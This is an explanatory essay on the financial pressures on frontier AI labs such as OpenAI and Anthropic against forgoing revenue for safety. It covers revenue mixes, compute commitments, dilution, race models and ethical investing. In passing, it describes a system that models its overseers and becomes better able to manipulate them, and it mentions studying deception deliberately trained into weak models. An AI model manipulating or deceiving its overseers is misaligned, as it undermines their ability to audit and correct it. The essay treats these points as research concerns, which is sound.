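# How investors and the market for researchers press AI companies not to give up revenue

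## What AI companies sell and what restraint would cost them

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Two of the largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, make their money by selling access to their models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, an assistant that converses with people and does many kinds of work for them. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, sells a family of models called Claude, mostly to businesses. Both companies need chips and data centres on a scale that few companies have ever paid for, and have turned to outside investors for the money.

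Some people who run AI companies believe the technology could do great harm, and they sometimes decide not to sell something, or to delay selling it. Commercial restraint is a company's choice to forgo or delay revenue for reasons of safety or mission. Investors, suppliers and prospective employees may penalize the company for this choice, or occasionally reward it. How hard they press the company depends first on how much revenue is at stake.

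Whether giving up revenue counts as restraint here depends partly on the company's motive. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, describes OpenAI putting more resources into its coding product, Codex, while abandoning a video app and some other projects. OpenAI gave up revenue, but this looks like an ordinary business decision to back the product that sells, so it was not restraint in this sense.

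### Three kinds of restraint

A company can restrict itself to one domain. The most important case here is science-only AI, which is built and sold only for scientific and engineering problems, without assistants or companions for the public. A company can also refuse a single source of revenue, such as advertising, chatbots offered as friends or romantic partners, or certain military uses, and keep the rest. Or it can delay a model and sell it to the same customers weeks or months later.

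These forms of restraint have little in common financially. Restricting the domain changes what kind of company it is, and probably what it trains its models on. Refusing advertising leaves the product unchanged. A delay loses the company only time if customers wait. That a company survived one of these is therefore weak evidence that it could survive another.

The strictest version of science-only AI comes from safety research. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, gives reasons to prefer AI systems that contain no models of human beings. A system that can predict what its overseers will approve of is harder to audit, because their approval is no longer an independent check, and it is also better able to manipulate them. Evan Hubinger, who later joined Anthropic, built on this in *An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020). Under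 his "STEM AI" proposal, developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it was not modeling anything else. Hubinger thought competitiveness was perhaps the biggest obstacle, since this confinement could drastically narrow the system's uses. But he also thought that solving problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology might yield larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. Another drawback he saw was that such a system could not help align other AI systems with people, because its safety depends on its never modeling people.

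### Where the money comes from now

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50 percent more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Sarah Friar, its finance chief, said that business customers and consumers each supplied about half. Business revenue had doubled in three months while consumer revenue grew 20 percent, as 孙 reports. These figures imply that consumers supplied more than 60 percent of revenue in the second quarter, so any estimate of what OpenAI would lose by leaving the consumer market will soon be out of date.

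The consumer half consists mostly of subscriptions. Roughly 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay. Advertising reached $1 billion in annualised revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year) by the end of August, less than 200 days after OpenAI introduced it. That is about $250 million a quarter, or 2.5 percent of the total. OpenAI has published no figure for coding, but *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that Friar named coding and cybersecurity products as drivers of the business side.

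Anthropic's accounts are more detailed because a company must file a registration statement, the S-1, before selling shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, cites the filing's figure of $16.96 billion for third-quarter revenue, compared with $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Customers who pay according to usage supplied 79 percent of that, and subscriptions 21 percent, according to Sacra's analyst profile, *Anthropic*.

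The two companies' totals are not directly comparable. 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026) points out that Anthropic counts the full value of what cloud companies sell on its behalf, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. The difference is not small, since about 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, a close reading of the revenue notes in the original S-1.

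Anthropic's filing does not report revenue from individual consumers separately. The subscription figure combines individual plans with plans for teams and large companies, so 极客公园 concludes that individual subscribers must account for less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, possibly much less. Anthropic does have a consumer business, contrary to what 杨 writes. That business carries no advertising, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) confirms that the company has no plan to introduce any.

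A major uncertainty is how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from coding. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code, the company's programming agent, the biggest catalyst of its growth, and puts its annualised revenue above $2.5 billion in February 2026. That would be 28 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 (about $9 billion), or 13 percent of its first-quarter revenue scaled up to a year (about $19 billion). Both figures are old, and both leave out the programming tools that other companies build on Claude and pay for by usage. PitchBook (2026) puts Claude Code's share of the market for coding tools in large companies at 54 percent.

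Employees on Claude's enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code cost their companies less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter. The top 5 percent of enterprise users, who did use it, spent about 20 times as much, according to 极客公园. An agent that reads a codebase, edits it, runs the tests and tries again uses far more computing than answering a person's questions does, and the customer pays for that computing.

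### What a science-only company would keep

No frontier lab publishes its revenue from science. Sacra finds that Anthropic has not established a commercially significant, separately disclosed revenue stream from scientific research, although it sells a test version of a science workbench and runs a life-sciences laboratory. Any estimate therefore rests on assumptions, the most important being how to treat revenue from code.

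Coding can reasonably be counted as engineering, since engineering departments buy it, its output either passes its tests or fails them, and users don't become emotionally attached to that output. A company that worries about lonely teenagers and companion chatbots could keep its coding business in good conscience.

By Kumar and Garrabrant's reasoning, a coding agent does not qualify as STEM AI, which aims to build systems that do not understand people. A coding agent takes instructions in ordinary language, works out what the person probably meant and reads files that other people wrote for their own purposes. It learned to do this from an enormous quantity of human writing, so it contains models of people. Coding would count as engineering if the aim were only to stay out of people's private lives. Coding products are also hard to keep separate from other products, because an agent that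 can write and run any program on a computer can do a good deal of office work. Sacra describes add-ons that already extend Claude Code to documents and data analysis.

The table gives three versions, applied to each company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The percentages are estimates built on these assumptions:

- Science and mathematics outside coding bring in 1 to 5 percent of revenue at both companies. This is a guess, with nothing firmer behind it than the absence of a disclosed figure.
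- Coding makes up between half and three-quarters of Anthropic's usage-based revenue, and between a quarter and half of its subscriptions.
- At OpenAI, coding makes up 30 to 60 percent of the business half and 5 to 10 percent of the consumer half.
- Between a tenth and a fifth of coding work is for scientific or engineering software, such as simulations, chip design and control systems. The rest is for shops, banks, offices and apps.

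| What the company may sell | Anthropic would keep | OpenAI would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics, no coding product | 1–5% ($0.2–0.8bn) | 1–5% ($0.1–0.5bn) |
| The same, plus coding for scientific and engineering software | 5–19% ($0.9–3.2bn) | 3–12% ($0.3–1.2bn) |
| The same, plus all other coding | 46–75% ($7.8–12.7bn) | 19–40% ($1.9–4.0bn) |

The cost of restraint ranges from almost nothing to three-quarters of a very large business, and nearly all of that range depends on one decision about coding. The low end of the last row may still be too generous to Anthropic. It would be 13 to 28 percent if we counted only Claude Code and assumed that its share had not grown since February.

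These figures also leave out how giving up one source of revenue would affect the others. Anthropic told investors that Claude has spread largely through developers and other professionals who start using it on their own and then persuade their employers to buy it. For that reason, 极客公园 explains, it records the computing used by free users as a sales and marketing expense. A company with no public assistant would lose that route into businesses, so even the coding revenue in the last row would probably shrink.

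Science itself could still become the big market, as Hubinger hopes. But the gains from a new drug or material go mainly to whoever owns it, while a lab that charges for computing time collects only a fee. To earn revenue in proportion to its discoveries, a science-only company would have to own some of them, then wait for the experiments and clinical trials that turn a computed result into a product. As the table shows, the market today pays mostly for software.

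### What a refused line or a delay would cost

Refusing advertising costs little by comparison, at least so far. OpenAI's advertising revenue of $1 billion a year comes to about 90 cents for each of its roughly 1.1 billion free weekly users. Anthropic does not publish its number of free users, but if it had 100 million and could earn the same amount from each, refusing advertising would cost it about $90 million a year, a little over 0.1 percent of its revenue. The advertising business is young, and revenue per user may rise a great deal. Anthropic may also offset some of the loss by using its refusal in marketing. After OpenAI began testing advertisements, Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign promising that Claude would stay free of them, according to Sacra.

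Enforcing rules against paying customers can cost a company more than giving up advertising. According to Sacra's account of the filing, Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is roughly $1.7 to $2.3 billion, several times what OpenAI earned from advertising over the same months.

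Turning a customer away may cost a company less than the customer's bill, however. Anthropic told investors that demand for its models exceeds the computing it has available. While that lasts, it can sell the capacity freed by losing one customer to another who is waiting. This reasoning holds for a line of business worth a few percent of revenue. It doesn't hold for a company that turns away nearly everyone, because there is no sign that enough scientists are waiting to replace them. It also hardly applies to advertising, which earns money from free users whose computing the company pays for anyway.

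The cost of a delay is harder to estimate, since the revenue may only arrive later. For a high estimate, suppose that Anthropic's revenue was due to grow 47 percent in the fourth quarter, as it did in the third, to about $25 billion, and that a late model pushed the whole growth curve back by six weeks. Fourth-quarter revenue would then be about 16 percent, or $4 billion, lower. The real shortfall should be smaller, because existing models keep selling and growth has other sources besides new releases. However, customers may leave, since many companies buy from both labs and move work to whichever has the better model. Anthropic added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and only $5.4 billion in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown largely to a period when its models compared less well with rivals', though he also mentions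 a seasonal dip as a possible cause. If he is right about the models, falling behind for a few months can noticeably reduce the revenue a company adds, even in a market that is still growing very fast.

### Valuation, dilution, equity and compute

A company's valuation is what investors think the whole company is worth, based mainly on the profits they expect it to make. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. Its annualised revenue had just passed $47 billion, so investors were paying about 20 times a year's sales. At that multiple, most of the price is for revenue the company does not yet earn, so a decision to forgo revenue can lower the valuation by far more than the revenue given up and make the next round of fundraising more expensive.

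Dilution is the fall in existing owners' share of a company when it sells new shares. The investors who put in $65 billion received 65/965 of Anthropic, or 6.7 percent, and every existing owner's share shrank slightly. At a lower valuation, the same sum would have bought a larger share.

An equity grant pays an employee in company shares, which usually vest, or become the employee's to keep, over several years. This makes employees investors too, so the pay they expect shrinks when the company's valuation falls.

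Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and running time that a company uses to train and operate models, is by far the largest expense. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58 cents for every dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second. The company attributed the increase mainly to $5 billion of capacity rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. Together with a $2 billion charge for matching donations, this turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million, as Rijo reports. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion from operations in the same quarter, more than its revenue.

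Anthropic has also committed to buying much more. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, added up seven contracts worth $630 billion in the company's first public filing, in October. Of that amount, 70 percent was non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz put all the commitments at roughly $800 billion. The November amendment to the filing gave an official total of about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Rijo calculated from the October filing that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those companies also resell Anthropic's models, so they have leverage over it as resellers as well as suppliers.

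The payments stretch to 2045, but half of the total, about $447.5 billion, falls due before 2031, according to Sacra. Of that, $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and payments then average around $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, scaled up to a year, is $68 billion. Even without any restraint, the company's present sales would not quite cover the first year of these commitments, let alone salaries, so the plan depends on growth.

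If Anthropic became a science-only company tomorrow but kept its coding business, the most favourable case in the table, it would earn between $31 billion and $51 billion a year and owe $70 billion a year at first and more later. Without coding, it would earn between $0.7 billion and $3.4 billion a year. The $146.6 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September would then run out during the second year, unless it could pass some of the capacity on to others or cancel those contracts that allow cancellation. A new company that sold only to scientists would have to raise money on the prospects of a market that barely exists yet, but it would not owe hundreds of billions of dollars for machines it had no customers for, because it would never have signed such contracts.

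## How lost revenue makes money harder to raise

Anthropic and OpenAI cannot yet pay for their next models out of sales, so they sell shares to investors. If a lab in this position gives up revenue, it has less money of its own, and at every round of fundraising it also gets less from investors for each percent of the company it sells.

### From revenue to the next model

Investors usually value an established company on its profits, but Anthropic had hardly made any by the summer of 2026. Bankers valuing it for its stock market listing instead used the company's own revenue forecast for 2028, Wang reported that August in *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*. Some backers expected a valuation of $2 trillion or more, as Gerut reported in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* (2026). That is about 10 times the 2028 forecast and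 43 times the company's annualised revenue in May. At that multiple of forecast revenue, a decision that cuts expected 2028 sales by $1 billion would lower the valuation now by about $10 billion.

Faster growth lets a company raise the same money by selling a smaller share of itself, and the terms can improve quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from roughly $5 billion at its September 2025 funding round to $47 billion in May 2026, according to The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* (2026). In the last three months of that period, its valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion, as Economics Online notes. If Anthropic had sold its $65 billion of new shares at the earlier valuation, the buyers would have received about 14.6 percent of the company instead of 6.7 percent.

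AI companies spend the money they raise on chips, data-centre capacity and researchers for the next model, whose quality helps decide how many customers they win or keep. PitchBook puts Anthropic's total fundraising at $126.8 billion, or about $2.70 for every dollar of annual revenue. If a company's revenue grows, investors pay more for the same stake at the next round, and the company can buy more compute. If revenue falls, the same stake can bring in less money, leaving less for compute and the next model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a one-year delay in the company's progress would be enough to bankrupt it, according to Economics Online.

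### An invented example

Suppose two labs train equally good models. Company A sells to everyone and has $50 billion of annual revenue. Company B has given up most of its products and keeps $10 billion. Investors value both at 15 times revenue, so A's pre-money valuation (its value before new money comes in) is $750 billion and B's is $150 billion. Each needs to raise $60 billion for compute and staff three times, and its pre-money valuation is the same in every round.

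A company worth V that raises I sells new investors a share of I / (V + I). A sells 60/810, or 7.4 percent, in each round, and B sells 60/210, or 28.6 percent. After three rounds, A's first owners hold 79 percent of their company, while B's hold 36 percent. B's first owners have a bare majority after the second round and lose it in the third.

To raise money on A's terms, B would need a valuation of 75 times its revenue. Even Palantir, a software company whose stock Wang describes as one of Wall Street's priciest, trades at 53 times the revenue it expects this year. SpaceX and the internet company Cloudflare, which bankers also considered as comparisons for Anthropic, trade at 41.6 times.

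The table shows how much B's first owners would keep after three rounds if investors valued it more highly, or if it needed less money.

| Valuation of B as a multiple of revenue | Raising $60bn a round | Raising $30bn a round | Raising $12bn a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 36% | 58% | 79% |
| 30 | 58% | 75% | 89% |
| 50 | 71% | 84% | 93% |
| 75 | 79% | 89% | 95% |

Halving the amount B raises reduces its dilution as much as doubling its revenue multiple would. If B, with a fifth of A's revenue, can also manage on a fifth of A's money, its dilution is no greater than A's.

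The price investors will pay for AI companies in general matters too. If it doubled, A's first owners would keep 89 percent and B's would keep 58 percent. If it halved, A's would keep 64 percent and B's only 17 percent. A company might therefore take on a restraint during a boom and find that it can't afford to maintain it in a slump.

Selling shares at a fair price does not in itself make the existing owners poorer, since they own a smaller part of a company that has more cash. B's owners lose because B spends each $60 billion by the next round and is worth no more than before. A lab that has to train a new model just to keep its customers is in roughly this position. If the money made both companies' valuations double between rounds, A's first owners would keep 87 percent and B's would keep 54 percent. If only A grew, B's first owners would still end up with 36 percent.

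The example understates B's disadvantage in one respect. A takes in $40 billion a year more than B, and could probably use some of that to pay for compute instead of raising the full $60 billion from investors.

### Why a restrained company may still need as much money

B needs as much money as A only if it has to train models as good as A's just as quickly. Economists and philosophers have studied this pressure to keep up by modelling AI development as a race.

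*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a ceiling μ, and chooses a level of safety precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions lower a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

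Suppose that no team knows how capable any of them is, itself included. If a team cuts its precautions slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. The cost is a slightly higher risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n. Gain and cost balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

and teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. With μ and e both at 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is 80 percent. If two teams mind a rival's success only half as much as a disaster, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

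Knowing more about one another can make the teams less careful. For two teams with μ and e both at 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent once each team knows both teams' capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead.

A delay for safety testing acts much like s in this model, since it directly slows the company down. Giving up a consumer product is different, because a company could drop the product and still train its next AI system just as fast if somebody gave it the money. Armstrong and colleagues leave out revenue, fundraising and investors, so their model cannot show whether anybody would.

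In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) count revenue lost by not building certain lucrative systems, such as a kind of facial recognition, among the costs of responsible development. They also explain why companies in most industries still invest in safety. Customers who can tell which products are safe pay more for them, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators set minimum standards. They think these pressures are the most plausible reason why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though drug companies also gain from reaching the market early.

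These incentives are weaker for AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay. But being first may be worth less than companies believe. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and where that advantage is large, companies have less reason to hurry.

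Askell and colleagues list five things that make companies in a race more willing to hold back together: confidence that the others will do the same, a large gain if everyone does, a small loss for a company that holds back alone, a small gain from exploiting the others' restraint, and a large shared loss if nobody holds back. Of these, investors most directly affect the loss from holding back alone.

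Investors can make an agreement between AI companies to hold back harder to reach, even without opposing it, if they are ready to desert whichever company holds back first. In an example with invented payoffs, two companies get 10 each if both hold back and 4 each if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 8. If p is the probability that the other company holds back, a company can expect 10p from holding back and 8p + 4(1 − p) from pressing ahead, so holding back is the better choice when p is above two-thirds. If investors punish a company that holds back alone, so that it gets −4 instead of 0, holding back is the better choice only when p is above 80 percent.

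More recent models also omit financing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months if the labs race and 69 months if they follow a common rule on how much compute goes into research. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partway, and most of the benefit is lost. The scenario is illustrative, and it assumes both the 18 months and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan also doesn't include revenue from customers in what the labs compete for.

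Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about companies that care only about profit. In their model, a disaster would end the profits of both firms. If the risk of disaster is high enough, the firms can hold each other to a safe pace without government help. If it is low, they race, and at levels in between either outcome is possible. But development costs nothing in this model, so a firm that pauses can never run out of money.

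Adding investors could change these results in either direction. A fund that owned shares in every lab would care little which one won and would lose everything in a disaster, so it might prefer them all to slow down. An investor with a stake in only one lab has more reason to want that lab to win.

### Investors who care about the mission

The cost of capital is the return that investors demand for their money. Investors who cared about safety might accept a lower return from B, which amounts to paying more for its shares. Could they pay enough to make up for the lost revenue?

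How much return investors would have to give up depends on when the profits arrive. Suppose that all of B's profits come in ten years and that ordinary investors want 15 percent a year (both numbers are invented). To lift B's multiple from 15 to 75, investors would have to pay five times as much for the same profits, which would reduce their return to about minus 2 percent a year. Research on ethical investing gives some idea of how much return real investors will give up.

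*The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) compared American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, which many investors shun, with similar companies in related industries. Institutions such as pension funds and insurers held about 23 percent of the shunned companies' shares, compared with 28 percent for the others. Mutual funds and hedge funds did not avoid them. Between 1965 and 2006, the shunned shares returned 0.26 to 0.29 percentage points a month more than the others, or a little over 3 percentage points a year. Their valuations, relative to measures such as the book value of their assets, were 15 to 20 percent lower. If investors marked company A down by 20 percent in the same way, its first owners would keep 75 percent of it after three funding rounds instead of 79 percent, a difference too small to help company B much.

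Shunning harmful companies and favouring good ones are part of the same mechanism in the model of Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2019), in *Sustainable Investing in Equilibrium*. Some investors get satisfaction from owning "green" companies, whose activities benefit other people, and dislike owning "brown" ones, whose activities do harm. Share prices adjust until the expected return on a company's shares, above the return on a safe asset, is

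β × M − (d / a) × g

Here M is the extra return expected from the market as a whole, β measures how strongly the company's shares move with the market, g is the company's greenness, d is the average strength of investors' taste for greenness, and a is their risk aversion. The greener the company, the lower its cost of capital and the higher its valuation, so a manager who cares only about the share price has a reason to make the company greener, even if no shareholder asks for it.

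Pástor and colleagues also worked out what this costs the investors. Suppose investors with half of all wealth would give up as much as 2 percent a year in returns to hold the companies they like. They give up only 1 percent compared with owning the whole market, because prices have already shifted the market towards those companies. Everyone else earns 1 percent more than the market's risk would justify. So strong tastes can move prices a lot if enough investors share them.

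At present they probably do not. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) estimates how much a company's cost of capital rises when ethical investors sell its shares. The effect depends on how much money those investors have, how many companies they avoid, and how closely the avoided companies' shares move with the rest. Ethical investors hold less than 2 percent of American stock-market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. The avoided shares move so closely with the rest that other investors need almost no extra return to buy them, and the estimated rise in the cost of capital is 0.44 basis points. If B's advantage were that size, the ten-year assumption above would add less than $60 million to its $150 billion valuation.

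Berk and van Binsbergen then looked at companies that entered or left a large social index and found little effect on their share prices. They conclude that ethical investors would need over 80 percent of the market to make a significant difference. An earlier version of the estimate was only 8 basis points, even with a trade group's much more generous count of ethical investors, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*.

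It would be wrong to infer that ethical investors can never matter, as Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2024) point out in *Sustainable Investing*, a review of this research. They simplified their own model and fed it nearly the same inputs, and got 0.49 basis points. The difference in expected return between avoided and other shares is

M × λ / (1 − λ) × 1 / (1 − τ) × v

where λ is the share of wealth that belongs to ethical investors and τ is the share of the market that they avoid. The last term, v, measures how far the avoided and other shares move apart, compared with the swings of the whole market. With λ at 2 percent the result is tiny. With half of all wealth it is 24 basis points, and under slightly different assumptions 33. When three-quarters of investors care, it reaches 100. On the ten-year assumption, 100 basis points would raise B's valuation by about 9 percent.

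The effect should be stronger for frontier labs than for the large portfolios in these calculations. There are only a few frontier labs, so an investor who avoids one may not find another with similar prospects, and v could be much higher than the 3 percent that the published inputs imply. If v were ten times as high and half of all investors cared, the gap would be 2.4 percentage points. That would raise B's valuation by 23 percent, but it needs to rise by 400 percent.

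Venture capital, which funds young private companies, is a closer comparison than the stock market. In a study that Pastor and colleagues cite, venture funds that aim at social impact as well as profit earned 4.7 percentage points a year less than traditional ones. If they earned less only because they paid more for the same profits, that premium would raise B's multiple from 15 to about 23, and its first owners would keep 50 percent instead of 36. This would be a real help to B, but it would close only a third of the gap with A. The effect may also be smaller, because the funds may simply have picked companies that did worse.

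Another problem is that these investors may not pay more for greater restraint. Pastor and colleagues describe an experiment in which experienced investors were willing to pay extra for a sustainable investment, but no more for one that cut carbon emissions by ten times as much. If investors in AI behave similarly, a lab could earn as much goodwill by refusing advertising, which costs it very little, as by giving up four-fifths of its revenue. Investors would reward it for appearing careful but would not compensate it for any further restraint.

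Anthropic's own history gives only anecdotal evidence. Eric Ries, who advises the company on governance, has said that nobody wanted to invest when it was worth $5 billion, and that the same people later begged to invest at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, according to The Irish Times. Anthropic had presented itself as a safety company throughout, and the biggest change was in its revenue.

Berk and van Binsbergen expect more from investors who buy voting rights or pay directly for projects that would lose money. These investors do not need to move the price of every share in the market, but somebody has to be willing to take the loss.

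### Where the loop breaks

Cheaper training would reduce the sum B has to raise only if B does not have to match what A does with the same savings. When compute gets cheaper for everyone, A can train a larger model for its $60 billion. Keeping up might even become harder for a careful company if better performance makes a given level of safety more expensive, which *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) calls a "safety tax". B gains most if its narrower purpose lets it use a smaller model than A's, and a science-only company would have to show that such a model can solve its customers' problems.

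Better models may also come to add less revenue. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are pushing down the price of using AI by an estimated 30 to 50 percent a year, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026). At that rate, a company has to sell 1.4 to 2 times as much output each year to keep its revenue level. If this left A with thin profits, investors might stop paying 15 times revenue for general-purpose products. For A to be worth no more than B, that multiple would have to fall to 3, and B would need some protection from the same fall in prices. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also doubts that spending billions on the biggest models makes the best sales pitch.

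Investors could also value B on science revenue that it does not yet have. Bankers already looked two years ahead when valuing Anthropic, so this is more plausible than a multiple of 75 makes it sound. At 10 times revenue two years out, B would be worth as much as A if investors expected its sales to reach $75 billion by then, seven and a half times their present level. Growth on that scale is possible, since Anthropic's annualised revenue grew ninefold in about eight months. But Anthropic sold mainly to businesses that could start using its models at once. Investors would need some evidence that laboratories and drug companies will buy as fast, and a few large contracts signed in advance would probably persuade them more than a promising discovery.

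Restraint can be worth the lost revenue if it makes the company less likely to lose a ruinous lawsuit or provoke a government into closing part of its business. Hong and Kacperczyk think that the risk of lawsuits explains some of the extra return on shunned shares, which falls to 21 basis points a month when tobacco companies are excluded. As a rough rule, a restraint that lowers a company's valuation by 2 percent is worth accepting if it removes a 2 percent chance of losing everything. Refusing a small product line could easily meet that test. B has given up four-fifths of its value, so its restraint would meet the test only if investors believed that A had an 80 percent chance of ending up worthless.

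A company's legal risk also depends on whom the courts hold responsible. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to other businesses, and assumes that only those businesses pay when something goes wrong. They may then pay the supplier to make the model safer. But a supplier that isn't liable gains no legal protection by turning customers away.

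## The argument that influence requires commercial scale

The owners of a lab that gives up most of its revenue, like the invented company B, may lose control of it. The people who run safety-focused labs have another reason not to give up revenue. They think a company that small could do little to make AI safer, because it could not afford the best models and its rivals would have no reason to copy it. If they are right, growth is part of such a lab's mission, and turning down revenue may do harm.

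### The argument as the labs make it

Anthropic and OpenAI have published all the steps of this argument, though in separate places:

1. Powerful AI will arrive soon, whether or not any particular careful company helps to build it.
2. Making it safe takes research on frontier models.
3. Training frontier models costs so much that a company needs large revenues, or investors who expect them.
4. A company at the frontier can change what its rivals do and what governments require.
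5. So a company that cares about safety should compete commercially at the frontier.

Anthropic set out the claims about powerful AI and safety research in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). OpenAI explained in 2019 why it needed billions of dollars, and Amodei has made the claim about rivals many times, most recently in two essays in the autumn of 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) state the conclusion most plainly in *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its models' character. They call commercial success central to Anthropic's mission, because it allows research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

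The conclusion also assumes that the company won't speed up AI so much that it cancels out the good it does, and that it will stay careful while it competes. Andy Matuschak, a software researcher, found *Core views* unpersuasive for roughly these reasons. He thought Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all have strong incentives to speed up AI, and that Anthropic had not explained why it would resist them or why other labs would pay attention to its safety work.

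### Whether powerful AI is coming anyway

In 2023 Anthropic expected AI to become far more capable within a decade, possibly matching people at most intellectual tasks. It based this forecast on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more computation and data. The computation used in the largest models was growing tenfold a year. Anthropic acknowledged that its own work might have biased it, but the forecast has held up well. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had become drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

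But a correct forecast doesn't show that AI would have come as quickly without the forecasters. Several of Anthropic's founders worked out the scaling laws, and the same team led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model, at OpenAI. In 2021, when Anthropic was new and had no product, it could reasonably think that its absence would change little. That is harder to believe now that Anthropic is one of the main competitors other labs are trying to beat.

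One early episode supports Anthropic's view. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, but chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude later, once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Waiting may have gained some time, but it did not stop other companies from catching up.

How soon AI arrives also depends on whether governments and companies can agree to slow down. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues concede that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But since September he has campaigned for pacing, or deliberately slowing the rate at which models become more capable. If he succeeds, "it is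 coming anyway" will be a weaker reason to compete, because the speed will depend more on an agreement than on any one company.

### Which safety research needs a frontier model

Anthropic gave four reasons why safety researchers need the largest models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles using feedback from AI. Researchers also have to see how their methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them can produce convincing evidence of it. OpenAI similarly claimed in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work came from its most capable models.

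Some of Anthropic's research doesn't fit this argument. Its interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a model, made their early progress on vision models and small language models. To study traits such as deception, Anthropic planned to deliberately train them into models too weak to be dangerous. It ruled out doing this with models capable of serious harm, so a frontier model would have been unsuitable.

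Other research does need the newest models. Testing an old model can't show whether a new one would help someone make a biological weapon. But this research is largely about the dangers of a product the company is about to sell. Any lab that builds such a model ought to do this research, so it can't be the reason for building the model. The better reason is that a careless rival might do the research badly or not at all, and a careful company can develop tests and safeguards that the rival can then use.

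Amodei's account of the history weakens the claim for 2023 and strengthens it for 2026. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive in significant ways. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, whereas he sees current models as an almost endless source of insight. If he is right, Anthropic could not have learned much about the most serious risks from the frontier models it had when it published *Core views*. The main benefit of competing at that time was that it could be at the frontier in 2026.

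Researchers can also study a frontier model without working for a company that sells one. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, access similar to an employee's, and he wants governments to require the same of other labs. For now this access depends on a lab's permission, and an evaluator cannot decide how the lab trains its next model. A lab somewhat behind the leaders would not need permission to study its own models and could decide how to train them. If today's frontier models are valuable to study, models like them will still be valuable in six months, although the newest models by then may pose problems that the older ones don't.

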